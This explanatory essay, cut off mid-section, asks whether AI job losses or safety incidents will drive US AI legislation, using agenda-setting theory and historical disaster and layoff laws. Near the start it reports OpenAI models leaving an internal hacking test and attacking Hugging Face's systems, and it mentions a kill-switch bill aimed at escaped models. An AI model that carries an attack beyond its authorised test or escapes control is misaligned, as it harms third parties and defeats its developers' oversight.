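# Whether job losses or safety incidents will drive AI law, and why it matters

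## How does a harm turn into a law?

Laws on dangerous or disruptive technology have often followed a harm that the public could see, such as a factory fire, an oil spill or the closure of a town's main employer. In 2026 members of the United States Congress were writing bills on artificial intelligence (AI) to address both accidents and lost livelihoods. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced on 23 July, would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of an AI model that had escaped control. It came days after models made by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke out of a test and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The AI Tax and Work Protection Act, introduced on 7 August, would tax large AI companies to pay for public jobs, according to *Casar Leads Introduction of New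 Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Greg Casar.

The two bills barely overlap, so a law that addressed only job losses or only runaway models would leave the other problem untouched. By that summer Congress had not agreed on a federal framework for AI, so the harm that first prompts it to act may determine what the country's first major AI statute covers. But the link between a harm and the law that follows it is weaker than it seems, and political scientists have spent some four decades working out why.

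Labour displacement means the loss of jobs, or of demand for certain kinds of work, because machines or software now do the work. It includes graduates who are never hired as well as clerks who are dismissed. A safety incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, or nearly does, through malfunction, through misuse or by acting against its instructions. In the Hugging Face attack, for example, OpenAI had prompted its models to attempt advanced hacking inside an internal test, and the models carried the attempt into a real company's systems. The attack was also a case of misalignment, which means that an AI system pursues aims or takes actions that its developers and users did not intend. Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on a very large scale, such as mass deaths or the loss of human control over AI. Nobody has yet seen an AI catastrophe of that kind, and most of the research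 on how harms become laws concerns harms that people have seen, so it may not apply to catastrophic risk.

Preventive rules, such as testing, licensing, inspection and design standards, apply before harm occurs. The Kill Switch Act would be one, since it would require developers to keep the technical means to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Compensatory rules apply afterwards, through unemployment benefit, retraining or payment to those who lost out. Liability can have an effect both before and after harm. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed making the developers and operators of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions,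 lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). A court would apply that rule only after the damage, but the prospect of it might make a company careful beforehand.

### What it means for a harm to "drive" a law

The prediction that job losses or accidents will drive AI law may mean that the harm will put AI on the agenda, get a bill passed, or determine the bill's contents. A harm does one of these without the others more often than one would expect.

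A harm can reach the agenda without leading to a law. According to *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), school shootings in the United States take up a great deal of legislators' attention but seldom lead to new policy, because the subject is so contentious that each side floods the debate with its own version of the problem and tries to deny space to the other.

In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska, which led Congress to pass the Oil Pollution Act in 1990. Congress had already been considering oil spill legislation for years, and according to Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997), the spill ended a fourteen-year deadlock.

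The hardest link to establish is between a harm and a law's content, and the attacks of 11 September 2001 show why it shouldn't be assumed. The attacks gave Congress the subject and the votes for a Department of Homeland Security. Congress moved the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which handles floods and hurricanes, into the new department. But the emergency response in New York and at the Pentagon had gone reasonably well under terrible conditions, and Birkland argues in *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* that nothing about the attacks suggested FEMA needed to be moved. He attributes the change to politicians pursuing immediate goals, security contractors looking for a new mission after the Cold War, and an untested belief that planning from Washington would work better than local improvisation. In his view, the reorganisation weakened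 the country's ability to handle natural disasters, though he adds that FEMA's decline had begun before the attacks.

So job losses could put AI on the legislative agenda without determining what the law says. If Congress took up AI because voters feared for their jobs, it could still pass a law about model testing if that was the draft available.

### Problems, proposals and moods

The best-known account of how subjects reach a legislature is *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), by the American political scientist John Kingdon. It describes three streams that run side by side. The problem stream contains the conditions that compete for officials' attention. Officials notice these conditions through indicators (statistics that show something getting worse), feedback on existing programmes, or a crisis. The policy stream contains proposals, which specialists, officials and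 lobby groups draft and redraft, sometimes for years, without any prospect of passing them. The politics stream consists of party control of government, the wishes of interest groups and the national mood, by which Kingdon means politicians' reading of what the public wants.

A policy window is a short period in which a proposal that was stuck can pass. It opens when someone joins the three streams: a widely discussed problem, a draft law that appears to solve it, and a majority with a reason to vote for it. If either the problem or the draft is missing, no law results.

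The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) appears to have been in the works before the public knew of the attack that drew attention to it. The bill's text carries a drafting stamp of 13 July, ten days before its introduction. On 23 July, Roll Call reported that Hugging Face had disclosed the attack the previous week (12–18 July). Unless someone wrote the bill in a day, work on it started before that disclosure. If so, the incident drove the bill's timing and had little to do with its content.

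Kingdon's account explains very well in hindsight why a window opened, but it is little help in predicting which crisis will open one. Thomas Birkland, a political scientist who has studied disasters since the 1990s, worked on this prediction problem.

### Why some disasters count for more than others

A focusing event, in the ordinary sense, is a sudden, rare and harmful event that draws the attention of the public and policymakers to a problem at the same time. Birkland's definition, which DeLeo and colleagues quote, is stricter. The event must be sudden and relatively rare, and it must do harm, or reveal the possibility of future harm, to a definable place or community. The public and policymakers must also learn of it virtually simultaneously, which has some political importance because it gives officials and industries no head start in shaping how the public understands the event. Birkland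 speaks of *potential* focusing events because nobody can be sure in advance how much attention one will attract.

What he calls his political model is an attempt to explain the differences. Attention to a disaster, measured by change in the legislative agenda, depends on five things, as Birkland (2005), in *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards*, lists them:

- media coverage;
- impact, counted in damage and deaths;
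- the scope of the disaster, or how widely its effects reach;
- mobilisation, meaning how many groups come forward to speak about it;
- tone, meaning whether those who speak favour or oppose the policy under discussion.

Damage is only one item on this list. An event can kill many people and change little if nobody organised takes it up.

Earthquakes and hurricanes make the best comparison, since both are natural, destructive and familiar. Birkland found that the model fitted earthquakes better, and that tone, the contest over policy ideas, mattered more for them. There is, as he puts it, more politics in earthquakes. The legal record is consistent with this. After a string of earthquakes from 1933 onwards, California passed laws on school buildings, hospitals, fault zones and unreinforced masonry, and Congress created a national programme to reduce earthquake hazards in 1977. Congress did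 not create a comparable programme for wind until 2004. Birkland could name only one hurricane, Andrew in 1992, that influenced state policy as much as the big earthquakes had.

Birkland gives several reasons. Earthquakes come without warning, so people dread them more and want sturdier buildings, whereas a hurricane forecast lets them board up and leave. Large earthquakes have repeatedly struck the same state, while hurricane damage is scattered. Earthquake safety relies on engineering, but hurricane safety relies on limits to land use, which landowners dislike. Above all, a large professional community of seismologists and structural engineers pressed for a national earthquake programme, and the equivalent community for hurricanes is small. He calls all natural-disaster policy "policy without publics" because no mass movement campaigns for better building codes, so progress depends on experts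 who already know which policies they want.

His count of what witnesses talked about in congressional hearings supports this. Earthquake witnesses talked mainly about disaster relief when they referred to a specific event, and about the national hazard-reduction programme when they didn't. Hurricane witnesses talked mainly about relief in both cases. Disasters prompted requests for money, while the case for prevention came from people who kept making it between disasters.

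The comparison cannot fully separate the influence of California's experts from the effects of its wealth and frequent earthquakes. Earlier disasters also helped produce those experts. Seismologists founded their professional society in 1906, the year of the San Francisco earthquake, when local boosters preferred to deny the hazard. Even so, the finding on hurricanes is hard to explain by damage alone.

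Oil spills and nuclear accidents suggest that the visibility of a harm also matters. The harm from the *Exxon Valdez* was highly visible, and public outrage over it broke the deadlock. The 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania had less concrete results. Its effects were, in Birkland's word, "intangible", and the dispute over nuclear power had already polarised. According to *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998), a focusing event usually changes the dominant issues in its field, after which some groups try to expand the issue and others try to contain it.

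Birkland's *Lessons of Disaster* lists further conditions for turning attention into a statute: media attention, importance to a large part of the public, advocacy groups for the issue, and existing policy ideas. DeLeo and colleagues cite research by O'Donovan suggesting that one-off disasters tend not to create opportunities for policy change, and that these opportunities arise as experience of the same failure accumulates.

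### How slow harms arrive

Legislators don't learn on a single day that software has eliminated much of an occupation. Job losses usually lack the suddenness and simultaneous discovery that Birkland's definition of a focusing event requires, so they have to reach the legislature by other routes.

Statistics are the most direct of these routes, and the drafters of the 2026 job bills include them in the text. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) reports that under a bill from Senator Ron Wyden, benefits could last 52 weeks once the unemployment rate reached 8.5 per cent, compared with the current standard of up to 26. The tax rate in the AI Tax and Work Protection Act would also rise if unemployment did. Unions provide another route by combining thousands of separate losses into one demand, backed by an identifiable organization with a budget.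 Two large unions, the American Federation of Teachers and the public employees' union AFSCME, support the AI tax bill. But unions are best at noticing losses among their own members, and much of the office work that AI threatens has few union members.

Because elections are held regularly, a harm that never causes a single dramatic event can still influence lawmaking by changing the public mood and sometimes the majority, both part of what Kingdon calls the politics stream. Geography can speed this up. American legislators represent places, so when a plant closes and nearby shops follow, a slow national trend becomes a local disaster in one member's district. The harm is then concentrated on what Birkland calls "a definable geographical area". Job losses spread thinly over offices in every city would give no legislator as strong a reason to act.

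The study by DeLeo and colleagues, including Birkland, is the most useful evidence on where slow harms fit, because it tests a large one, COVID-19, against Birkland's definition of a focusing event. The pandemic was rare and plainly harmful, but it fell short of the definition in three ways. It was not sudden, since weeks passed between the first reports from China and the spread of infection in the United States. It was global rather than concentrated in one place or community. And officials knew of it before most of the public did.

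COVID-19 still took over the agenda. The study counted mentions of emerging diseases in the *Congressional Record*, which reports what members say on the floor, and in the *New York Times* for each quarter from 1995 into 2020, and compared them with the number of cases worldwide. A rise of one standard deviation in COVID-19 cases, about 1.7 million, went with almost 70 per cent more entries in the *Record* and over 300 per cent more newspaper stories. These percentages are rough, because COVID-19 existed in only three of the 103 quarters and the paper treats its model's coefficients as percentages, which is a fair approximation only when they are small. The ranking of diseases is still informative. The oddest result is for avian influenza, where a one-standard-deviation rise of about eight cases went with 32 per cent more entries in the *Record*. Eight cases cannot explain that increase,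 so members of Congress were presumably reacting to what the virus might become. This suggests that a feared catastrophe can hold a legislature's attention with very few victims.

DeLeo and colleagues list eleven laws that Congress enacted in response to COVID-19 between March and August 2020, including a $2 trillion relief programme. The laws paid for stimulus, testing and care, or loosened the rules of existing programmes. None tried to change policy to prevent another pandemic. DeLeo and colleagues expected reform of the public health system once the crisis receded, but their study stops in 2020, so it cannot show whether a long emergency only delays preventive reform or stops it from happening.

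From this they conclude that indicators and focusing events lie on a continuum, sorted by how fast signs of harm accumulate and how long the harm lasts. When cases rise quickly and the harm persists, as with COVID-19, the public comes to treat the crisis as one event, attention jumps at milestones such as the hundred-thousandth death, and several policy windows open one after another, mostly for relief. When cases rise slowly over a long period, as with avian influenza, policymakers have time to prepare, and in that case they used it to revisit emergency organisation and vaccine liability laws. A short, sharp event draws attention but fades before anyone learns much. Labour displacement could follow the COVID-19 or the avian influenza pattern, depending on how fast jobs are lost.

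### An accident and a layoff compared

Safety incidents and job losses differ in how easily people can trace them to a cause, as well as in how suddenly they happen. OpenAI confirmed that the attack on Hugging Face came out of its own evaluation. An employer who cuts staff may cite AI, but weak demand, high interest rates or earlier overhiring could explain the same cut. There is also no agreement yet that the harm to jobs has arrived. Casar's office said in August that AI had already caused layoffs at technology companies, law firms and banks, while Blake wrote in October that widespread AI-driven unemployment had not yet materialised. Both statements can be true, so legislators can cite whichever one supports their position.

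Clear attribution does not guarantee blame, however. DeLeo and colleagues note that when an event seems unforeseeable, those responsible can blame chance rather than human failing. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack an "unprecedented cyber incident", and the word "unprecedented" can make an event seem unforeseeable, whether or not the company meant it that way.

The victims also differ in how easily they can organise. An accident has few victims, often strangers to one another, and the people whom the next accident will hurt do not know that it will. Catastrophic risk is the extreme case, because it threatens nearly everyone, and so broad a group has no lobby in Washington. Displaced workers are numerous, know that they have lost something and may belong to a union. But people who leave a trade tend to leave its union, and those who never found a first job have no former colleagues to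 organise with.

Whether a harm leads to a law also depends on who would bear the costs of the remedy. The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980) that the politics of a measure depends on whether its costs and its benefits are each concentrated on a few people or spread over many. A small group with much at stake is more likely to organise than a large group whose members each have little at stake. Wilson's four types fit the AI proposals fairly well, though it is open to argument which type each proposal belongs to.

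| Who gains | Who pays | Wilson's type | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many, a little each | A few, heavily | Entrepreneurial politics | Shutdown capability for developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time |
| A few, heavily | A few, heavily | Interest-group politics | A tax on large AI companies to fund jobs for displaced workers |
| A few, heavily | Many, a little each | Client politics | Retraining grants for particular trades, out of general taxation |
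| Many, a little each | Many, a little each | Majoritarian politics | Longer unemployment benefit for anyone who loses a job |

Laws are hardest to pass under entrepreneurial politics, because the companies that would pay have strong reason to fight them and the public that would gain has little reason to notice. Wilson thought such measures passed when a skilled advocate used a scandal or crisis to rouse the public and put opponents on the defensive. Preventive safety rules therefore need accidents in a way that job measures do not. Retraining, for example, appeals to those who receive it and those who run the courses, and nobody pays enough to object. Many of the job bills before Congress in October 2026 centred on training, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026).

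### What the theory predicts for AI

Birkland's word "potential" can make his theory impossible to refute, because if an event changes nothing, one can say afterwards that it was not focal. Stating the expectations in advance avoids this problem. For AI, they are roughly as follows.

1. Bills about AI accidents should arrive in bursts, within weeks of a widely reported incident. Bills about jobs should track unemployment figures, large layoff announcements and the electoral calendar. The job bills of 2026 already strain this, because their sponsors offered them ahead of mass job losses. If such bills keep coming while employment holds up, then fear is doing the work that the theory gives to statistics.

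2. An incident should produce a statute only where a draft and organised backers existed beforehand, and the statute should resemble the old draft more closely than it resembles the incident. A law full of provisions that nobody had proposed until the accident would count against Kingdon.

3. Visible damage should matter more than danger. An intrusion into a computer network leaves little to photograph, and a near miss leaves less. Both should go the way of Three Mile Island, with long hearings and thin legislation, all the more so once the parties have taken opposite sides on AI. Strict rules on frontier AI after an incident without visible victims would show that the theory underrates expert warning, as the avian influenza figures hint it may.

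4. Laws that answer job loss should mostly compensate, and training and longer benefits should pass well before any tax on AI companies. A jobs law that obliged developers to test their models or obtain a licence would be a clear exception. Laws that answer accidents should contain preventive rules where specialists have stayed organised between incidents, and otherwise little beyond relief and liability.

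5. A fast and lasting rise in unemployment should dominate Congress for months. That could lead to crowding out, in which one issue takes up the attention, time or political effort that another would have received, as terrorism did to natural hazards after 2001. It could also open window after window, as COVID-19 did, and let advocates of safety rules attach their drafts to a relief package. Disaster research has examples of both and no way yet of telling in advance which to expect.

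## Which accidents led to safety laws, and what did those laws require?

Several of the strictest American safety laws passed within about two years of a single accident. There had usually been earlier deaths, earlier proposals and a campaign already under way, so it is hard to say how much of the law the accident caused. Other accidents, some deadlier, led to weak laws or none, so looking only at the famous cases would overstate how much disasters influence the law.

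### The Triangle fire, 1911

On 25 March 1911 a fire at the Triangle company's blouse factory in New York killed 146 people, most of them young women. Workers on the ninth floor found locked exits, and the fire department's ladders reached only the seventh, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *The New York Factory Investigating Commission*. The legislature set up the commission on 30 June that year and passed most of the resulting laws between 1912 and 1914.

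Both the hazard and the demand for reform existed before the Triangle fire. State law already said that factory doors "shall not be locked, bolted or fastened during working hours", but a first conviction brought a fine of only $50, as Murray explains in *The Triangle Shirtwaist Factory Fire* (2023). Workers at Triangle had gone on strike over safety, wages and hours in 1909, and the owners had responded by firing 150 union sympathisers.

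Reformers formed a Committee on Safety and lobbied for an inquiry. They were lucky that a fire in the state house at Albany, a few days after Triangle, had made legislators receptive. Robert Wagner and Al Smith, two of the most powerful legislators, led the resulting commission and could later push its bills through. Its staff investigated 3,385 workplaces, and the inquiry extended to harms unrelated to fire. At the first hearing, the commission's counsel, Abram Elkus, called unsanitary conditions a "less obvious but greater menace" than fire, and the commission went on to study lead poisoning, ventilation and the chemical industry.

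Thirteen of the 17 bills the commission submitted in its best years became law. These laws covered fire safety, ventilation, sanitation, machine guards and lifts, with special rules for foundries and bakeries. The Department counts 20 safety and health laws in all, while PBS counts 33, including employment rules for women and children.

New York had passed a workers' compensation law in 1910, before the fire, but the state's highest court struck it down in March 1911 as a violation of employers' property rights. Voters amended the state constitution in November 1913 to allow such laws. Murray credits the fire with helping to bring about workers' compensation, but judging by the dates, it seems to have revived an existing effort. The victims' families settled for $75 per death, while the factory's owners collected about $400 per victim from their insurer.

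There is little evidence on whether the new code saved lives, and the Department's history gives no figures for factory deaths before and after it. In 1913 the police arrested one of Triangle's owners for again locking a factory door during working hours, and he paid a fine of $20. Employers' allies in the legislature then tried to weaken the code, and it survived largely because the governor vetoed all but one of the bills they passed.

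### The Grand Canyon collision, 1956

Two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon on 30 June 1956, killing all 128 people aboard. Both planes were outside controlled airspace, where pilots had to see and avoid one another. A controller in Salt Lake City had reports that both planes were at 21,000 feet and were expected to cross the same line on the map at the same minute, but the rules did not require him to warn the pilots, according to the FAA's *Lockheed L-1049 Super Constellation and Douglas DC-7*. President Eisenhower signed the Federal Aviation Act on 23 August 1958, almost 26 months after the collision.

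Experts had expected such an accident. The United States had 80 mid-air collisions between 1950 and 1955, though none between two large airliners. In 1955 a government study, the Harding Report, found that the need to improve air traffic management had become critical, and in February 1956 Eisenhower appointed Edward Curtis to draw up a plan. That same month the director of the Flight Safety Foundation warned that a fatal collision between two large transport planes would be the worst thing that could happen to aviation.

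Within weeks of the collision, civilian and military officials settled a long dispute over which navigation system to use, and in August 1957 Congress passed a law to modernise the airways. The main reform, an independent aviation agency, took longer. Curtis recommended it in May 1957, but it took two fatal collisions between military and civilian aircraft, within a month of each other in 1958, to persuade Congress to act at once, according to *Air Law*, a comment in the *Michigan Law Review*. Senator Mike Monroney introduced the bill on 21 May, and it became law three months later.

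The Federal Aviation Act of 1958 moved air traffic control and safety regulation out of the Commerce Department, where they had lacked money and status, into a Federal Aviation Agency whose head reported to the President. The Act mainly settled who would make the rules. In December 1960, two airliners collided over New York, killing more than 130 people. According to the FAA's official history, the new agency then limited speeds near airports and required pilots to report broken navigation equipment. Collisions over North Carolina in 1967 and Indiana in 1969 each killed more than 80 people. The FAA attributes the later decline in risk to compulsory traffic control at high altitude and to onboard collision-warning devices. Although collisions continued after the Act, it had created an agency that could add a rule after each one without waiting for Congress.

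### The Farmington mine explosion, 1968

An explosion at a coal mine near Farmington, West Virginia, killed 78 miners on 20 November 1968. Investigators never determined the cause, according to the federal Mine Safety and Health Administration's *Mine Disaster*. President Nixon signed the Coal Mine Health and Safety Act on 30 December 1969.

Congress had been passing coal mine laws since an explosion at Monongah, in the same county, killed more than 350 men some sixty years earlier. Most of those laws had loopholes or no money for enforcement, according to West Virginia Public Broadcasting. In 1951 an explosion at West Frankfort, Illinois, killed 119 miners, many more than at Farmington. Congress responded with a bill so weak that President Truman denounced its shortcomings as he signed it. e-WV, West Virginia's online encyclopedia, blames the bill's weakness on lobbying by coal operators.

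The miners were far better mobilised in 1969. Television had shown the Farmington disaster as it unfolded. Ken Hechler, a West Virginia congressman, paid to bring hundreds of miners and the Farmington widows to Washington. Doctors toured the coalfields to explain black lung, a disease caused by breathing coal dust, and that spring 40,000 miners defied their union and went on strike over it. The explosion had drawn the country's attention, but the campaign was also about this disease, which killed slowly and out of sight.

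According to MSHA, the Act required four federal inspections a year at every underground mine and two at every surface mine, with fines for all violations and criminal penalties for wilful ones. Inspectors could shut mines down, and miners gained the right to ask for an inspection. The Act also set health standards for the mines and paid benefits to miners disabled by black lung. It is the clearest precedent here for combining preventive rules and compensation in one statute, and the same campaign had demanded both.

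According to the encyclopedia, the Act "nearly eliminated" the earlier series of mine disasters. That is a historian's judgement, and mining methods and the number of miners also changed over those decades. Congress thought the law incomplete, since in 1977 it expanded miners' rights and required mine rescue teams.

### Two accidents without deaths: *Exxon Valdez* and Three Mile Island

The *Exxon Valdez* spilled nearly 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska on 24 March 1989, killing no one directly. The Oil Pollution Act followed in August 1990.

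After the spill broke the long deadlock in Congress, members were still closely divided over who would pay. The House passed its oil spill bill by 375 to 5 in November 1989, according to the legislative record in Kahn (2007), *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts?*. Members voted 279 to 143 to let states keep their own, often tougher, liability rules. They also voted 213 to 207 to remove the liability cap for companies whose negligence caused a spill, but the next day they rejected a near-identical amendment by 185 to 197.

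The House bill set limits on liability and created a fund to pay for damage. The final Act also phased in double hulls for tankers and banned from Prince William Sound any vessel that had spilled more than a million gallons, according to *4 Disasters that Shaped US Environmental Policy* by Lion, an environmental compliance training company. Large tanker spills have become much rarer worldwide since the 1970s, but the decline was well under way before 1989, so the Act explains at most part of it.

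The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island had come ten years earlier, on 28 March 1979. Very little radiation escaped, and nobody died or was injured. Public support for building more nuclear plants fell from 57 to 46 per cent within about two months, and opposition rose from 30 to 45 per cent. But Congress passed no major safety law. In June the House voted 235 to 147 against a ban on licensing new plants in states without an approved evacuation plan. In November it voted 254 to 135 against a six-month halt to construction permits, even though the halt would have affected at most eight plants and a presidential commission had just criticised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

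The House approved milder measures, voting 350 to 10 for another $5 million to train inspectors and 217 to 161 to require the NRC to report which reactors complied with specific safety regulations. At the time, some plants less than five years old were ten to fifteen years behind current standards because the NRC had exempted them from newer rules.

The regulator and the industry made most of the changes themselves. The NRC tightened its rules on operator training and emergency planning, and it began to staff an operations centre around the clock. In December 1979 the power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and lets companies compare their performance. The Option Space, a blog, credits the changes with improving safety but says they raised costs, and notes that the United States approved no new commercial reactor until 2012. No American power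 reactor has had a comparable accident since, but such accidents were so rare before 1979 that their absence is weak evidence for any particular reform.

### Do disasters change votes?

Kahn, an environmental economist, tested this with five disasters. Besides Three Mile Island and the *Exxon Valdez*, he used Love Canal, a toxic dump in New York State; the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, India, which killed more than 2,000 people; and the 1986 Chernobyl reactor explosion. He compared how members of the House voted on 15 measures soon after these events with how they voted across 380 environmental measures. On average, support fell on the 15 measures, whereas it should have risen if disasters shocked legislators into action. Liberal members from the Northeast were the most likely to become more supportive.

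The result is weaker evidence than it appears that disasters don't increase support for stricter rules. Kahn acknowledges that campaigners may ask for more after a disaster, and a member of Congress who has moved towards stricter rules can still vote against a very strict one. The 15 votes also come from the scorecards of the League of Conservation Voters, a campaign group that selects key votes and leaves out lopsided ones, such as the 375 to 5 vote on the oil bill.

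Of the 15 votes, the environmental side won seven of the eight on toxic chemicals and oil, but only one of the seven on nuclear power. A year after Bhopal, the House voted 212 to 211 to make American companies report their emissions of dangerous chemicals to the public. Fifteen months after Chernobyl, it voted 300 to 119 against making reactor owners compensate accident victims in full. Both accidents killed people abroad, so the domestic politics of each industry probably mattered more than the disaster. This is only a reasonable guess, because there were so few votes and most were on amendments to the same handful of bills.

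### Accidents that brought little or no statute

The studies of offshore oil, nuclear power and finance in *Policy Shock* (edited by Balleisen, Bennear, Krawiec and Wiener, 2017) show that governments can do a great deal after a crisis without passing a law. *Recalibrating Risk* (Wiener, 2014), a set of conference slides that preceded the book, lists the options: replacing officials, requiring more disclosure, tightening standards, raising penalties, funding research, reorganising agencies or handing tasks to private bodies such as insurers.

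An explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig on 20 April 2010 killed 11 workers and released about 4.9 million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico, nearly twenty times as much as the *Exxon Valdez* had spilled. In response, the Interior Department suspended deep-water drilling, wrote stricter rules for wells and split its offshore regulator, the Minerals Management Service, into three. Carrigan's *Reform in Real Time*, a chapter of *Policy Shock*, lists the reforms and includes no drilling safety statute. Congress passed the RESTORE Act in 2012, but that law directed most of the water-pollution fines from the spill to the recovery of the Gulf coast.

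Carrigan's figures show that the spill held public attention only briefly. Two national newspapers ran 20 articles on offshore oil and gas in March 2010 and more than 200 in May, but by August the number was nearing its usual level. Before the spill, Americans who put economic growth ahead of the environment outnumbered those with the opposite view by 15 percentage points. Less than a year after the explosion, they outnumbered them by 18 points.

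One of the new rules, in preparation since 2006, made safety-management plans compulsory. The industry's own association had long recommended such plans. This fits Kingdon's account, in which a crisis frees a stalled proposal. The break-up of the regulator doesn't fit, because earlier reformers had wanted to combine its functions more closely. Carrigan thinks the break-up changed little in practice, but he argues that a symbolic reform can be useful when public alarm is temporary, because it can keep a government from locking in rules that voters will soon stop wanting. People who expect an AI accident to produce a bad law could make the same argument, though it assumes that the public judges the danger correctly once it has calmed down.

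On 17 April 2013, a fire at a fertiliser depot in the town of West, Texas, detonated ammonium nitrate stored there and killed 15 people, most of them emergency responders. Congress passed no new statute on storing the chemical. President Obama ordered federal agencies to review chemical safety, and the Environmental Protection Agency issued stricter rules in January 2017, but the next administration withdrew most of them in 2019. Texas passed a modest law on storage and inspection in 2015. The hunt for the Boston Marathon bombers, who had attacked two days before the explosion, dominated the news that week. This may have contributed to the lack of federal legislation by drawing attention away from the explosion.

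Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) suggest in *Recalibrating risk* that Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy also belong among the crises that did not lead to significant regulatory change. Natural disasters do lead governments to spend more. But according to Birkland, between 1988 and mid-1996 the main federal programme for reducing future damage cost less than 2 per cent of what the government spent on general disaster relief, and a community could receive money from the programme only after suffering a disaster.

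### Safety laws without a disaster

Some of the broadest safety laws had no triggering accident. President Nixon signed the Occupational Safety and Health Act on 29 December 1970, about a year after the Coal Act. Its supporters pointed to roughly 14,000 deaths a year in American workplaces, most of them one or two at a time. President Johnson had proposed such a law in January 1968, ten months before Farmington, but Congress did not pass it. Farmington and the miners' strike no doubt helped the second attempt, but they don't explain why the law covered most private employers.

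The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious harm. It also authorised the Labor Department to set standards and inspect workplaces, and created a research institute. Congress wrote this preventive law in response to a slow harm that legislators knew mainly through statistics. Deaths at work have since fallen from about 38 a day to around 15, while the workforce has roughly doubled. But the death rate was already falling before 1970, and many workers have moved out of dangerous trades, so it is uncertain how much the Act contributed.

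An industry may also ask for regulation. According to a short history by the FAA, fatal crashes were routine in the 1920s, and aviation companies believed they could not win enough customers without federal safety standards. Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in 1926 at their urging, and the government began to license pilots and certify aircraft. Balleisen and colleagues note that Congress created the Acid Rain Program in 1990 without a preceding crisis.

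### What the cases have in common

A comparison of the accidents shows how poorly the number of deaths predicts the law.

| Accident | Deaths | Safety statute | Time to enactment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle fire, 1911 | 146 | New York's factory code | 1 to 3 years |
| West Frankfort mine, 1951 | 119 | Weak federal mine law | About 7 months |
| Grand Canyon collision, 1956 | 128 | Federal Aviation Act | 26 months |
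| Farmington mine, 1968 | 78 | Coal Mine Health and Safety Act | 13 months |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | 0 | None of importance | – |
| *Exxon Valdez*, 1989 | 0 | Oil Pollution Act | 17 months |
| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | 11 | None on drilling safety | – |
| West, Texas, 2013 | 15 | No federal statute | – |

The law that passed fastest was also one of the weakest. In *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change*, Balleisen (2014) warns that significant reform often takes a decade or more, as after the 2008 financial crisis, because causes are hard to establish and rules are hard to write. His conditions for significant rather than cosmetic reform largely match Birkland's, including a stalled proposal, severe harm and repeated crises. He adds clear villains and victims, and a public that feels the same thing could happen to them.

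The four strong statutes fit parts of that list. In each case people had been demanding reform before the accident, and in aviation and mining accidents kept happening. A clear culprit seems unnecessary, since nobody found the cause at Farmington and investigators of the Grand Canyon collision concluded only that the pilots had not seen each other in time. Persistent advocates seem more important. The Committee on Safety, the striking miners and, in aviation, a senator and a presidential adviser kept working after news coverage had faded.

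Earlier proposals cannot fully explain why some accidents led to statutes, because proposals often predated the accidents that didn't. The workplace rule adopted after Deepwater Horizon, for example, was based on a four-year-old proposal. Before Three Mile Island, Deepwater Horizon and West, federal regulators could already write rules for the industries involved, which gave Congress less reason to act. The *Exxon Valdez* is an exception, since it led to a statute even though the Coast Guard already regulated tankers. If this explanation is even partly right, Congress would have more reason to pass a statute after a serious frontier AI accident, because it has not given any agency the power over AI developers that the NRC had over reactors.

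Eight accidents cannot establish any of this firmly, partly because historians remember these cases largely for what followed. Balleisen and colleagues say they chose crises after which regulation typically did change, so their book can explain how reform happens but not how often. The 80 mid-air collisions from 1950 to 1955 did not lead to a Federal Aviation Act, and they rarely appear in lists of focusing events. The time to enactment also depends on which accident one counts from. The Coal Act came thirteen months after Farmington and more than sixty years after Monongah. For the accidents in the table since 1979 that led to no strong statute, a more divided Congress may be as much the reason as anything about the accidents.

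In *Silver Linings*, Matejova argues that scholars give too much weight to background conditions and too little to disasters themselves, and that major oil spills pushed institutions onto paths nobody had planned. The fourteen years of failed oil spill bills support that view, since the proposals evidently could not pass without a major spill. The Occupational Safety and Health Act is evidence against it. Settling the question would require starting from accidents instead of laws, for example by recording what the legislature did after every mine explosion above a certain size. Kahn's study comes closest to that, but it covers only five disasters.

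## Which job losses led to laws, and what did those laws do?

Job losses have led to fewer well-known laws than accidents have, and the laws that followed job losses rarely limited the machines that replaced workers. Governments mostly paid for retraining, extended benefits or required notice of layoffs. In the earliest case here, Parliament made the workers' form of protest a capital crime.

### The Luddites and the Act of 1812

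The Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machinery because employers were using it to replace skilled workers and drive down wages. The attacks began in Nottinghamshire in 1811 and spread to Yorkshire and Lancashire in 1812, according to The National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd*. There is no reliable count of the jobs at stake. Nottinghamshire knitters had worked on stocking frames for generations, and they objected largely to employers who used wide frames to make cheap goods at lower rates of pay.

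These workers could not legally form trade unions. In 1809 Parliament had also repealed a set of old rules for the woollen trade, including a sixteenth-century ban on the gig mill, a machine that raised the nap on cloth. Some of the machine-breakers had therefore just lost legal protection against the machines they attacked. Besides breaking machines, the workers sent petitions and held public protests.

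The government sent 12,000 troops, according to Macmillan's *The English Luddites and Machine Breaking*. On 14 February 1812 the Home Secretary introduced a bill to make breaking a stocking frame punishable by death. The existing penalty was seven to fourteen years in a penal colony. The bill became law five weeks later.

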